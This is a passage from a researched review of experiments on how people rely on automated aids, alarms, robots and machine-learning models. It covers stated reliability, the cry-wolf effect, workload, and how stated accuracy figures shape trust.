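Bartlett and McCarley also fitted the model with the half-sized adjustment. It assumes that the operator forms her own impression of every image and requires less evidence for whichever answer the aid has given, but still more than she should. It fitted the data as well as the model with fixed shares (they scored 2,375 and 2,374, where lower is better and differences under three are negligible). Models in which the operator always goes with the better judge, or says "orange" if either she or the aid does, scored hundreds or thousands of points worse.

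Of the two models that tied, the half-sized adjustment predicts that a person overrules the aid when she feels sure, while fixed shares predicts that she overrules it just as often when she is guessing. An experiment that mixed easy and hard images could distinguish the two models. Liang's students overruled the algorithm mostly where they were confident, which seems to favour the half-sized adjustment.

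Bartlett and McCarley also prefer it, because people surely have some common tendency. This argument seems weak, since Schuler and Yang's students had two opposite tendencies. Bartlett and McCarley's better argument is that people make the same mistake when no machine is involved. In ordinary detection tasks, when experimenters change how common the signals are or the penalty for each error, people shift their response bias in the right direction but too little. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call this way of using an aid "sluggish".

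If under-use of good aids is mostly a case of this general habit, the participants may have fully believed the 93% figure but not changed their behaviour enough in response. That would also explain why different ways of displaying the aid's confidence made no difference.

Alternatively, the participants may not have believed the stated reliability. Their bias fitted an aid that was right 78% of the time. They and the aid would agree on 79% of images, so perhaps they mistook the rate of agreement for the aid's reliability, despite the feedback. Bartlett and McCarley don't report asking participants how reliable they thought the aid was. The answers would distinguish people who doubt the stated reliability from people who accept it but respond too weakly. Better evidence for it would help only the doubters.

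For people who respond too weakly to a stated reliability, a designer could also state how often to overrule the aid. An ideal participant who was right 84% of the time alone would overrule an aid that was right 93% of the time on only about one image in 29. Operators could follow the instruction "Overrule it about once in 30 images, when you feel certain" without any calculation. This would suit only a job where the operator's accuracy and the mix of cases are fairly stable.

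### Wanting to decide

Some people may know that the aid would do better and still prefer their own answer. Researchers call this an intent error, as opposed to misjudging which of the two is more accurate. Cornelius (2015), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, looked for intent errors in a simulation of soldiers deciding whether to fire. Some participants could take advice from a machine that never made errors. They made fewer wrong decisions than unaided participants, but they still made some, and those took longer than the unaided participants' wrong decisions. This looks more like hesitation about whether to accept the advice than carelessness, although it's hard to be sure from response times.

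People who under-use a machine that is never wrong can't be reacting to its errors, so they must either doubt that it is perfect or want to make the decision themselves. Cornelius also offered participants 0, 3 or 6 points for each correct decision, and the number of points had no significant effect. In one of the orange and blue experiments, participants who gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for a wrong one did no better than participants without points, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. These stakes were tiny, so we can't infer much from either result about people whose pay or safety depends on the decision.

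The instructions may have encouraged participants to decide for themselves. Bartlett and McCarley told them that they were free to disagree with the aid and ended with "Use your own best judgement". A conscientious student could take this to mean that the experimenter did not want them to copy the aid 100 times in a row. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that in experiments where the best response is always the same, participants may wonder whether they are supposed to step in now and then, and start trying things out. Laziness would have led participants to copy the aid more, because copying was the easiest policy, and it was also better than what most of them did.

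At work the operator is usually responsible for the outcome, whatever the aid reported. She may expect more blame for accepting bad advice than for her own misjudgement, or the other way round in an organisation that treats the aid's report as official. On the 21 images in 100 where the two disagree, the aid is right on 15 and the operator on six. If she expects more than two and a half times as much blame for wrongly following the aid as for wrongly overruling it, she will minimise the blame she expects by keeping her own answer every time they disagree. Her score will then stay at 84%, even if she is told again that the aid is right 93% of the time.

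## Why do people keep following an aid they know to be unreliable?

Following an aid that is usually wrong can be the best thing to do, because the right response to an alarm depends on the stakes as well as on the PPV. Let L be what an operator saves by responding to a true alarm, after paying for the response, and let N be the cost of a needless response. She should answer when

PPV × L > (1 − PPV) × N

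or, rearranged, when the PPV is higher than N / (L + N).

Suppose a ship has to cross water that the mine-hunting program has searched, and only 30% of the program's boxes hold a mine. Steering round a box takes two hours. Hitting a mine would put the ship out of action for 100 hours (an optimistic figure), so a detour that avoids one saves 98. On average, a detour saves 0.3 × 98 = 29.4 hours and wastes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The captain should therefore steer round every box, although 70% of them are empty, until the PPV (the share of boxes that hold a mine) falls to 2/100, or 2%. The program's PPV is almost exactly 2% in water with 10 mines per 1,000 images.

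Now suppose she can send an underwater drone to look at a box first, at a cost of k hours, and that the drone makes no mistakes. A check is better than a blind detour when (1 − PPV) × N > k, and better than ignoring the box when PPV × L > k. She should therefore check when

k / L < PPV < 1 − k / N

Schuler sets out the same rule and credits it to Yang. If the drone takes one hour, the captain should check any box with a PPV between about 1% and 50%, which includes the 30% boxes. If it takes an hour and a half, a check takes longer than the 1.4 hours it saves on average, and she should follow the box without looking. So an operator who blindly follows an alarm with a 30% PPV may do so because checking would take more time than it saves.

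### The 70% break-even

Wickens and Dixon's break-even point of about 70% refers to overall reliability, not PPV, and comes from laboratory tasks with different stakes, so the ship does not necessarily contradict it. The break-even point does suggest that people misuse weak aids. An operator who ignored a 60% reliable aid would do as well as she does alone, so if she does worse with it, she must have followed it when she shouldn't have, or it must have distracted her.

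Wickens and Dixon also found, according to Schuler, that operators with poor aids protected their performance on the second task. Some of the apparent misuse may therefore have been a trade-off, with operators accepting more detection errors to gain time for the other task. Wickens and Dixon's regression predicted performance from reliability, so it doesn't show whether operators who had been told how reliable the aid was made better trade-offs than those who hadn't.

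Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once looked at behaviour rather than performance, and it separates following a report blindly from checking it. On average, people blindly followed 44% of alarms and 60% of silences, and checked 59% of alarms and 35% of silences. (The percentages for alarms add up to more than 100 because they come from different sets of studies.) As aids became less reliable, people followed them less and checked them more. Below a PPV of about 70% for alarms and an NPV of about 60% for silences, people were more likely to check than to follow.

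Schuler thinks that operators check appropriately, because the crossing point for alarms is close to Wickens and Dixon's 70%. This is weak evidence, since the crossing point is a PPV and the 70% is an overall reliability. By the rule above, the PPV at which people should stop checking also depends on what they lose by checking and by responding needlessly, which can differ between experiments. The data on checking alarms also come from only three articles.

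The gradual decline in following is more informative about weak aids. At the rate Schuler found, blind compliance would be only about 44 percentage points lower at a PPV of 30% than at 90%. In a single experiment with fixed stakes, someone who applied the rule would switch from following every alarm to following none at some PPV. The decline would look gradual if stakes differed between studies, or if some people followed only some of the alarms whatever the PPV. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on individuals.

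### Alarms that nobody could check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments. In the first, 56 students played operators in a chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system judged the quality of containers, about six a minute. When the system showed a red light, a student could send the container for reworking or let it pass, but could not inspect it. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the best policy was to rework every flagged container if more than half of the alarms were correct (a PPV above 0.5), and none if fewer than half were.

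These students knew how reliable the system was. They first worked through 100 practice containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and their estimates of the system's hits and errors were usually close to correct. Then the experimenters showed them the exact numbers.

With PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, most students answered nearly every alarm. With PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least 90% of alarms, three answered nearly all of them, and the other 16 answered some. The table shows how much accuracy students lost by answering some of them. Its last two columns give the share of alarms on which a student would be right if she could not tell true alarms from false ones.

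| PPV | Alarms answered by students who answered some | Right at that rate | Right with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 64% | 70% |

At a PPV of 0.3, about 47 containers in 100 set off an alarm. A student who responded to 47% of these alarms lost about 35 points per 100 containers compared with one who ignored them all, equal to the points for 24 correct sums. Responding also took time away from the sums, and students with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed more sums than those with higher PPVs.

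High stakes could explain the three students who answered everything. A student who answers every alarm at a PPV of 0.3 behaves as if letting a bad container through were more than 2.3 times as bad as reworking a good one, and she may have kept her own idea of what matters in a chemical plant despite the points. But high stakes can't explain why the other 16 answered only some of the alarms, because whatever stakes a student has in mind, answering all of them or none is at least as good.

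The students' behaviour looks more like probability matching, although they answered more alarms than matching would predict at every PPV (at 0.3 the difference could have been due to chance). Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students were reluctant simply to ignore alarms and answered some as a compromise. Some may also have thought they could guess which alarms were true, even though the order was random.

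Responses to green lights were a clearer case of people following an aid they knew to be poor. In the group with a PPV of 0.9, four containers in five were bad, and the system missed so many that its NPV was only 0.41. A green light was more likely to be wrong than right, so the best policy was to rework every container that got one. Only two students did, while others reworked some. Perhaps it felt odd to send back a container the system had just approved, or they did not want the extra clicks.

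Because every student heard the exact numbers, the experiment can't show whether stating them reduced misuse. It does show that some people still follow a poor aid too often after they have both learned and been told that it is poor. An instruction such as "ignore every alarm" might help them more than the numbers do.

### The cry-wolf effect

The other common response to false alarms is to stop answering them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. People can also answer slowly instead of not at all. Manzey and colleagues report that people in a study by Getty and colleagues (1995) mostly answered quickly when the PPV was 0.39 or more and slowly when it was 0.25.

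By the rule for answering alarms, the cry-wolf effect is a mistake only when the stakes are high enough. With a PPV of 0.1, ignoring the alarms was the best policy for Manzey and colleagues' students but would be disastrous for the ship's captain. It is therefore risky to apply results from laboratory experiments that penalize misses and false alarms equally to jobs in which a miss is far worse. A person who keeps answering low-PPV alarms loses points in such an experiment but may be acting sensibly at work.

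In an earlier study, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used alarms with PPVs of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Most participants answered alarms roughly in proportion to the PPV, though they tended to answer somewhat too many. Only about 10% went to an extreme, answering every alarm at 0.75 or none at 0.25. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 35 of the 56 students went to an extreme. One likely reason is that those students had a hundred practice trials with a buzzer and then saw the exact numbers, which would make the best policy easier to find.

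### When the operator can check

Bliss (2003) reviewed seven of his earlier studies, with PPVs between 0.50 and 0.75, and counted the people who answered every alarm or none. When participants could check each alarm, 0% to 12% did this. When they could not, up to 52% did, and most of them answered every alarm. According to Schuler, the participants who could not check knew the alarms' overall reliability. At these PPVs, answering every alarm was sensible if they had no other information and a missed event was at least as bad as a needless response, so it would be wrong to count this as misuse.

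In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check the raw data behind each alarm, and participants left far fewer alarms unanswered. The reduction persisted in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, participants also had another task to do, and they ignored more alarms.

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where an alarm is most uncertain. But Schuler reports that in the third and fourth experiments they checked most at 0.3. This makes sense if participants minded a missed fault more than a needless response. Checking is most useful at the PPV where answering and ignoring an alarm are equally good, which is N / (L + N), where L is the loss from a missed fault and N the loss from a needless response. If that point is 0.3, a missed fault must count 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as a needless response.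 People who weigh the two errors this way should also answer an alarm with a PPV of 0.4 when they have no time to check it.

The students in Schuler's experiment with five aids could also check, but they were given no reliability figure and had only feedback to learn from. The table shows how they responded to alarms in the first and last 25 trials.

| PPV | Followed without looking | Ignored without looking | Checked |
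|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 0.33 | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 0.46 | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 0.57 | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 0.67 | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

Experience alone stopped most of the blind following of the least reliable alarms, and most of the change at a PPV of 0.18 came within the first 50 trials. Telling these students the PPV could have prevented only their early mistakes. In the first 25 trials, a student with that aid heard about 11 alarms and blindly followed two more than she would have at her later rate. She lost about three points each time compared with ignoring the alarm, so knowing the PPV would have gained her about seven points, when the group averaged 247 in those trials.

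The students with a PPV of 0.46 are the exception, because they followed more alarms as time went on, although more than half were false. Schuler calculates that they should have ignored all of them. He estimates that each check lowered the tracking score by four points, with five points at stake in the detection task, so that checking would be a bad idea at any PPV. His estimate is probably too high, because it compares trials with and without checks, and students checked most at the beginning, when they were also worst at tracking. Even so, following an alarm without checking was only slightly worse than ignoring it, losing 2.7 points on average instead of 2.3. Most of these students went on checking, which was the better choice if a check lost them less than 2.3 points.

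### Alarms and silences of equal quality

People tolerate some kinds of unreliability more than others. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which blind compliance fell by about 25% when the PPV fell from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell by the same amount when the NPV fell from 98% to 93%. Participants thus tolerated 20 more false alarms per 100 alarms about as readily as five more misses per 100 silences. Gérard and Manzey attribute this to a wish to avoid errors of omission, or failures to act when action is necessary.

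Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared an aid that often gave false alarms with one that missed failures equally often. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when it left the safe range. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and two groups had aids that were right on 60% of the trials. One gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials and missed no failures, so 40 of its 72 alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.56). The other missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms, so 40 of its 72 silences were correct (an NPV of 0.56).

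The experimenters told students which kind of error to expect but gave them no figure, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. Students whose aid gave false alarms wrongly agreed with 35% of them, while those whose aid made misses wrongly agreed with only 5%.

Those who accepted false alarms were misusing the aid. When half of all trials contain a failure and 56% of alarms are true, an alarm is very weak evidence of a failure. The unaided students had a d′ of 3.03, and someone with that sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would report a failure on about 7% of trials without one. Weighing the alarm correctly would raise that rate by about one percentage point, not to 35%.

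The second aid's silences probably did less harm because students had time to catch its errors. A failure stayed on the gauge until the end of the trial, at least 18 seconds later, so a student could miss it at first and still report it. An alarm, however, called for an immediate decision. Students also had instructions to respond as quickly as possible and could not take a response back.

The students with the false-alarm aid took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while unaided students took 0.9 seconds to respond to the same failures. Dixon and colleagues think this suggests that the aided students were checking the gauge before they agreed. If so, some of them saw a gauge in its safe range and accepted the alarm anyway, perhaps because the gauge was hard to read and they relied on the alarm when unsure. The joint d′ in this group was 2.04, far worse than without the aid. With eight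 students per group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the gap between 35% and 5% is large.

Telling students which error to expect did not prevent the misuse. Students with the first aid should have known from this that they could ignore the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they tracked worse than students without any aid, even on trials where the aid stayed silent. Telling them that 56% of alarms were correct might have helped them respond to the alarms, since "not perfectly reliable" could describe an aid that is right 95% of the time.

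### Too much to do

A weak aid becomes more attractive to operators as their workload grows. McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula studied this in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (1998), using a simulated ship's display. At regular intervals, participants received a new list of signals, some from vessels and some only noise, and had to match the signals to vessels already on the screen. They could do this themselves or hand any vessel over to an automatic tracker, which matched signals by position.

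In the first of two experiments, the tracker had four levels of reliability. McFadden and colleagues expected participants to neglect all but the best, as people had in earlier research. Participants did use the better trackers more, but they all made some use of even the worst one that worked at all. How much they used a tracker depended on both the tracker and how well they could do the task by hand.

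The second experiment varied the number of vessels. With many vessels, most participants kept handing them over to the tracker whether it was good or mediocre, and those who handed over more vessels kept track of a larger share. With fewer vessels, some participants who began with the less reliable tracker used it less.

Handing work to a poor tracker makes sense when an operator has more than she can handle. Suppose she can follow eight vessels by hand and the tracker follows half of those it receives. With eight vessels, she should keep them all. With 12, she would lose four, and giving those four to the tracker saves two. Her own accuracy doesn't matter for those four, because she was not going to follow them. Assigning them to the tracker is worthwhile as long as the benefit outweighs the effort of doing so.

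The system also limited the harm from failures. When the tracker could not match a vessel to a signal, it marked the vessel on the display and left the signal in the participant's list so she could take over. Wrong matches were harder to spot. When the tracker was reliable, some participants did not notice its errors even though they had feedback and enough time to correct them.

Participants in the second experiment based their expectations at least partly on which tracker they used first. The display could also show a running score for the tracker over the last ten updates. A stated reliability figure would have given the busiest participants little reason to change what they handed over, since they would have been right to give the tracker the vessels they could not track themselves whether it was 50% or 90% reliable. But it could have helped them decide how often to check the tracker's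 work.

Extra work made people hand over more vessels to the tracker, but it made Manzey and colleagues' participants ignore more alarms. Both results make sense if busy people choose whatever takes the least effort. Handing over a vessel saves work later, whereas ignoring an alarm in the simulated plant saved the several clicks needed to answer it. In Schuler's task, pulling a trigger was much quicker than switching displays to look for a threat, and the students who had an aid with a PPV above 0.5 followed more of its alarms as they spent more of their time on tracking.

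The effort of switching an aid on can also affect whether people use it. McFadden and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirlik (1993) in which people flew a simulated helicopter and sometimes had to type in commands. Kirlik expected them to turn on the autopilot while they typed, but none did, partly because turning it on usually took longer than one step of the typing.

Workload does not always visibly affect how often people use an aid. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people chose when to use one. In the first, people managing a simulated warehouse used the aid about equally often in the easy and hard versions. But their self-confidence was also the same in both, so the hard version may not have felt much harder. In the second, people searched for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty,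 and use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, use depended on how heavy people felt the workload was.

Patton also found that people used the aid more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Someone can therefore follow an aid she barely trusts if she trusts herself even less. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, likewise question the usual theory that reliability affects behaviour through trust. If they are right, lowering an operator's trust in a weak aid won't necessarily make her stop following it. An operator who is told that an aid is 60% reliable knows it is poor, but she still has a reason to use it if she is overworked or thinks she would do no better herself.

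## Do the findings carry over to robots and machine-learning aids?

In most classic experiments, the experimenter fixed the aid's error rate, and the errors were roughly random. This is usually not true of robots and machine-learning models (programs that learn to make predictions from past examples). Designers measure a model's accuracy on test cases, which may differ from the cases it is used on. Its errors often cluster in particular kinds of case, many of its users have had no training, and a software update may change its accuracy. Some of these differences make a stated accuracy figure less useful, but clustered errors can make it more useful to state accuracy separately for each kind of case.

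### A robot that fails in some places

In *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, Talone (2019) had participants guard the edge of an area in virtual reality while a robot teammate searched it for target objects. The robot was 90% reliable in some surroundings and 10% reliable in others. Some participants got minimal information about the robot's reliability and the factors that influenced it, and others got complete information. Talone also varied how serious the consequences were if the robot missed an object.

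The fully informed participants relied on the robot more where it worked well and less where it worked badly. Suppose a robot works in half the areas and fails in the other half, so that its overall reliability is 50%. Someone who knows only that figure has no reason to treat one report differently from another. If she also knows where the robot fails, she can accept its reports in the good areas and search the bad ones herself, which makes her trust specific in Lee and See's sense.

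Participants got the reliability information and the explanation of what influenced it together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. With reliability levels as far apart as 90% and 10%, telling participants "good here, bad there" might have worked just as well as giving them the percentages.

The severity of the consequences had no effect on how appropriately people relied on the robot. This is less surprising given the rule for cross-checking, under which a participant should check the 10% reliable robot when an error is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a check, and the 90% reliable robot when it is more than 10 times as bad. If the high-risk version raised that ratio from two to eight, for example, the best policy would still be to check the first robot and not the second.

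### Stated accuracy against twenty cases

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three large experiments with paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,994 people read about real speed-dating encounters and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set.

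Participants saw the same predictions whichever accuracy figure they were given, and all the figures were true. Yin and colleagues had built four models whose accuracy on 500 test cases matched the stated figures, but which gave identical answers on the 40 cases in the experiment.

During the first 20 cases, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. According to the summary in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people given no figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time, and the highest figures raised this only to about 80%.

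After those 20 cases, everyone saw a screen with their own score and the model's, which was 80%. The effect of the stated figure then shrank. It had explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, and now it explained 1.4%. If the spread within each group stayed the same, the gaps between groups fell to a little under half their size. (He and colleagues describe the effect as cancelled out, but it was still statistically significant.)

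That is a large response to 20 cases. Pooling them with the 500 test cases would move an estimate of 90% to 89.6% and an estimate of 60% to 60.8%, so nearly the whole gap would remain. If people's willingness to switch rises in proportion to how accurate they believe the model is, they gave the stated figure less weight than 20 cases of their own. That may have been reasonable, since nobody had assured them that the test cases resembled theirs. But a model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% was weak grounds for doubting the 90% figure.

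In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 cases right. Half of the participants had been told the model was 60% accurate, and half had been told 90%. The table shows how likely the model would be to get 11 or fewer right, or all 20 right, if the stated accuracy held for these cases.

| Model's score on the first 20 cases | If 60% accurate | If 90% accurate | Did the stated figure still affect switching? |
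|---|---|---|---|
| 11 right | 40% | 0.006% | No |
| 20 right | 0.004% | 12% | Yes |

In each row, one group had overwhelming evidence that the figure it had been given did not apply. People who had heard 90% and saw a score of 55% seem to have dropped the figure, as they should have. But people who had heard 60% and saw a perfect score still followed the model less than those who had heard 90%. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found the same asymmetry in beliefs about a classic aid.

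The third experiment makes this parallel less secure. Its 1,042 participants were told that the model's accuracy was either 50% or 90%, and the stated figure still mattered even after they saw the model score 55%. Yin and colleagues attributed the difference to the wider gap between the two stated figures. The observed score affected how often people followed the model, whichever figure they had been told.

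### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, all the groups followed the model more after the screen than before it, even people who had expected 95% accuracy and found 80%. Disappointment should have made those people follow it less. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 3.4% of them had matched or beaten the model, and roughly six in ten had scored 60% or lower, judging from the counts in the paper.

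Every group saw the screen, so people could also have followed the model more because they were getting tired. The second experiment is some evidence against this. People who had been told the model was 90% accurate and then learned that it had scored 55% were presumably just as tired, but even those who had done worse than the model did not clearly follow it more afterwards.

Yin and colleagues recommend that people make some predictions themselves before they use a model, so that they learn how good their own predictions are. Liang and colleagues' results with mammograms and moving dots support this advice.

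Half the participants in the first experiment earned a flat $1.50 plus ten cents for each correct answer, and the bonus made no difference. Someone who improved from 60% to 80% correct over the 40 cases would have earned only 80 cents more.

### Figures around 75%

He and colleagues asked whether people ignore a stated accuracy because they don't really understand percentages. Their 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the percentage along with a comparison to the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid or the punctuality of French trains.

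The percentage by itself had no detectable effect. Participants were right on 54% of the loans without it and 55% with it. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so participants who always copied it would have scored 70%. The difference between the two groups has a standard error of about two points, so the experiment could have missed a gain of four or five points but not one of 15.

The comparisons did not help either. The group that saw them was right on only 48% of the loans, significantly worse than the other groups, although it did not follow the system significantly less. He and colleagues suspect the comparisons drew attention to the risk of error. Some participants distrusted weather forecasts or had never taken a French train, and others thought the percentage was already clear enough. People who were less comfortable with numbers did not benefit more from the comparisons.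 A follow-up study with 248 people, each of whom saw several comparisons, also found that the comparisons were not enough to produce appropriate use of the system.

He and colleagues conclude that people overestimate their own skill at judging loans, which is plausible. In a pilot study, 20 people working without the system were right on 43% of the same ten loans, worse than tossing a coin (the experimenters had picked several hard ones). Someone that inaccurate should switch to the system's answer whenever they disagree, because it will be right in about three disagreements out of four if its errors are independent of theirs. Participants who had the system switched in about four disagreements out of ten.

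The result also agrees with Yin and colleagues' experiment better than it first appears to. In that experiment, stating an accuracy of 70% had no more effect than stating none, and only figures of 90% and 95% made a difference. A figure of 75% may be too close to what people already assume about a model of this kind to affect them. Mayer and colleagues' students assumed about 89% for automated systems in general, but predicting romance or loan repayment probably sounds harder than running a machine.

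Newer experiments have stayed in the same range. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI system had been about 76% accurate in the past. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing its answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. If the system was right on 76% of these questions too, seeing its answer closed only a third of the gap between their accuracy and the system's. Judging from the test statistics, there were only about 27 participants, but the gain from seeing the answer was very consistent across them. All of them had read the 76% figure, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it.

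*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), where DGP stands for "data-generating process", does include that comparison. Participants decide whether the person in a photograph is under or over 21 with help from a model's recommendation. One group is told nothing about the model. The other reads that the model is right about 76% of the time, and that this is better than most people but worse than the very best. The comparison with other people addresses the overconfidence that He and colleagues suspect, but comparing the two groups can't separate its effect from that of the percentage. It may not be enough to curb overconfidence, since a similar warning didn't stop people in the honours-roll experiment from trying to beat the rule.

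The evidence that stating a high accuracy for a machine-learning model has an effect comes mainly from the 2019 experiments. A new test at 95% accuracy, with a comparison group told no figure, would be more informative than another at 75%.

### What a test score leaves out

Laypeople may not think to ask whether a model was tested on cases like their own. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and others (2018) in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. They paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less to whether the training data were relevant. Relevance matters because accuracy measured in one setting may not hold in another. For example, a mine-hunting program tested mostly on sand does worse than expected over rock.

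*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) studies the problem as a market in which participants repeatedly choose among AI systems, some of which are "lemons", or bad buys. The experiment varies the share of lemons and how much participants can find out about the systems. Its tutorial explains both accuracy and data quality. It seems right to treat these separately, because a system that is 90% accurate on poor data may be worse for a buyer than one that is 80% accurate on cases like hers.

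Machine-learning researchers call the hit rate "recall" and the PPV "precision". Yin and colleagues report that in a survey by Kay and others (2015), people judging classifiers for uses such as monitoring electricity tended to care more about recall than precision, though how much more depended on the use.

Yin and colleagues would like designers to describe the test data alongside the score, so that users can work out where the model is likely to do as well as it did in testing. This is hard for a layperson, but easier for someone like Talone's participants, who only had to recognise what kind of place the robot was in.

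How far these findings apply to trained users is uncertain. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. Various attempts to make people use advice more appropriately helped in seven papers, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Professionals should know their own accuracy better than a novice who has just seen two example loans, and they can often recognise an unusual case. However, Liang and colleagues cite evidence that experts reject advice more often.

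### When users live with the results

Yin and colleagues' participants used the model for 40 cases and saw one summary of its performance. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, gave people much more feedback. In their experiments, more than 400 people played an online game in which they chose where to drill for oil. Most had a system that recommended locations with low, medium or high accuracy. Each player drilled 75 times and saw the yield after each attempt.

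Players followed the recommendations to a degree that matched the system's accuracy, and their scores rose accordingly. Their answers to a questionnaire at the end varied less with the system's accuracy than their choices had. Holland and colleagues found a similar split between trust and dependence with a drifting aid. A company that surveyed its users could therefore wrongly conclude that they hadn't noticed a poor system, when they had already adjusted their behaviour to it.

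The stakes are higher for people whose income depends on the advice. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 ride-hailing and food-delivery drivers, who worked through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, a tool that estimated their earnings for each hour of the week and recommended the best hours to work given their availability and goals. Some drivers saw only average estimates. Others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings.

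A range tells the driver roughly how far off the average may be, though the estimates are not a reliability figure, and she finds out at the end of a shift how the estimate turned out. Drivers who thought the estimates accurate trusted the tool more and were more willing to rely on it. Ranges increased trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to reduce it by making the tool's errors more visible.

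A simple calculation may explain why. Suppose the tool is as good as it can be, and earnings fall above and below the average about equally often. A driver who sees only the average will earn less than it about half the time and may well feel that the tool let her down. With the same tool and the same income, a driver who sees the range will fall below the pessimistic figure only about one time in ten. If that is the reason, stating the likely error in advance protected trust by changing which results drivers counted as failures.

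The study has limits. Chen and colleagues split 51 drivers among four versions of the display, or about 13 per version. They also measured how accurate drivers thought the estimates were, and a driver who already trusts the tool may judge a slightly wrong estimate more leniently. Feedback is also incomplete in real use. A driver who follows the schedule learns what she earned in the recommended hours but not what she would have earned in the hours she stayed home, so she can't tell whether the tool chose well.

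### When an update moves the errors

Software updates can make even a good understanding of an aid outdated. For example, in every 100 cases, an aid might get all 60 ordinary ones right and 30 of the 40 unusual ones, making it 90% accurate. A user who has learned this pattern checks only the unusual cases, and if her checks are perfect, she gets all 100 right.

An update then makes the aid right on 57 of the ordinary cases and 36 of the unusual ones, which raises its accuracy to 93%. The designer can truthfully announce an improvement, but if the user keeps her habits, she will now get 97 cases right instead of 100. She won't notice the three new errors because she doesn't check the ordinary cases, and the announcement gives her a reason to check even less. She would need to know the aid's new accuracy for each kind of case.
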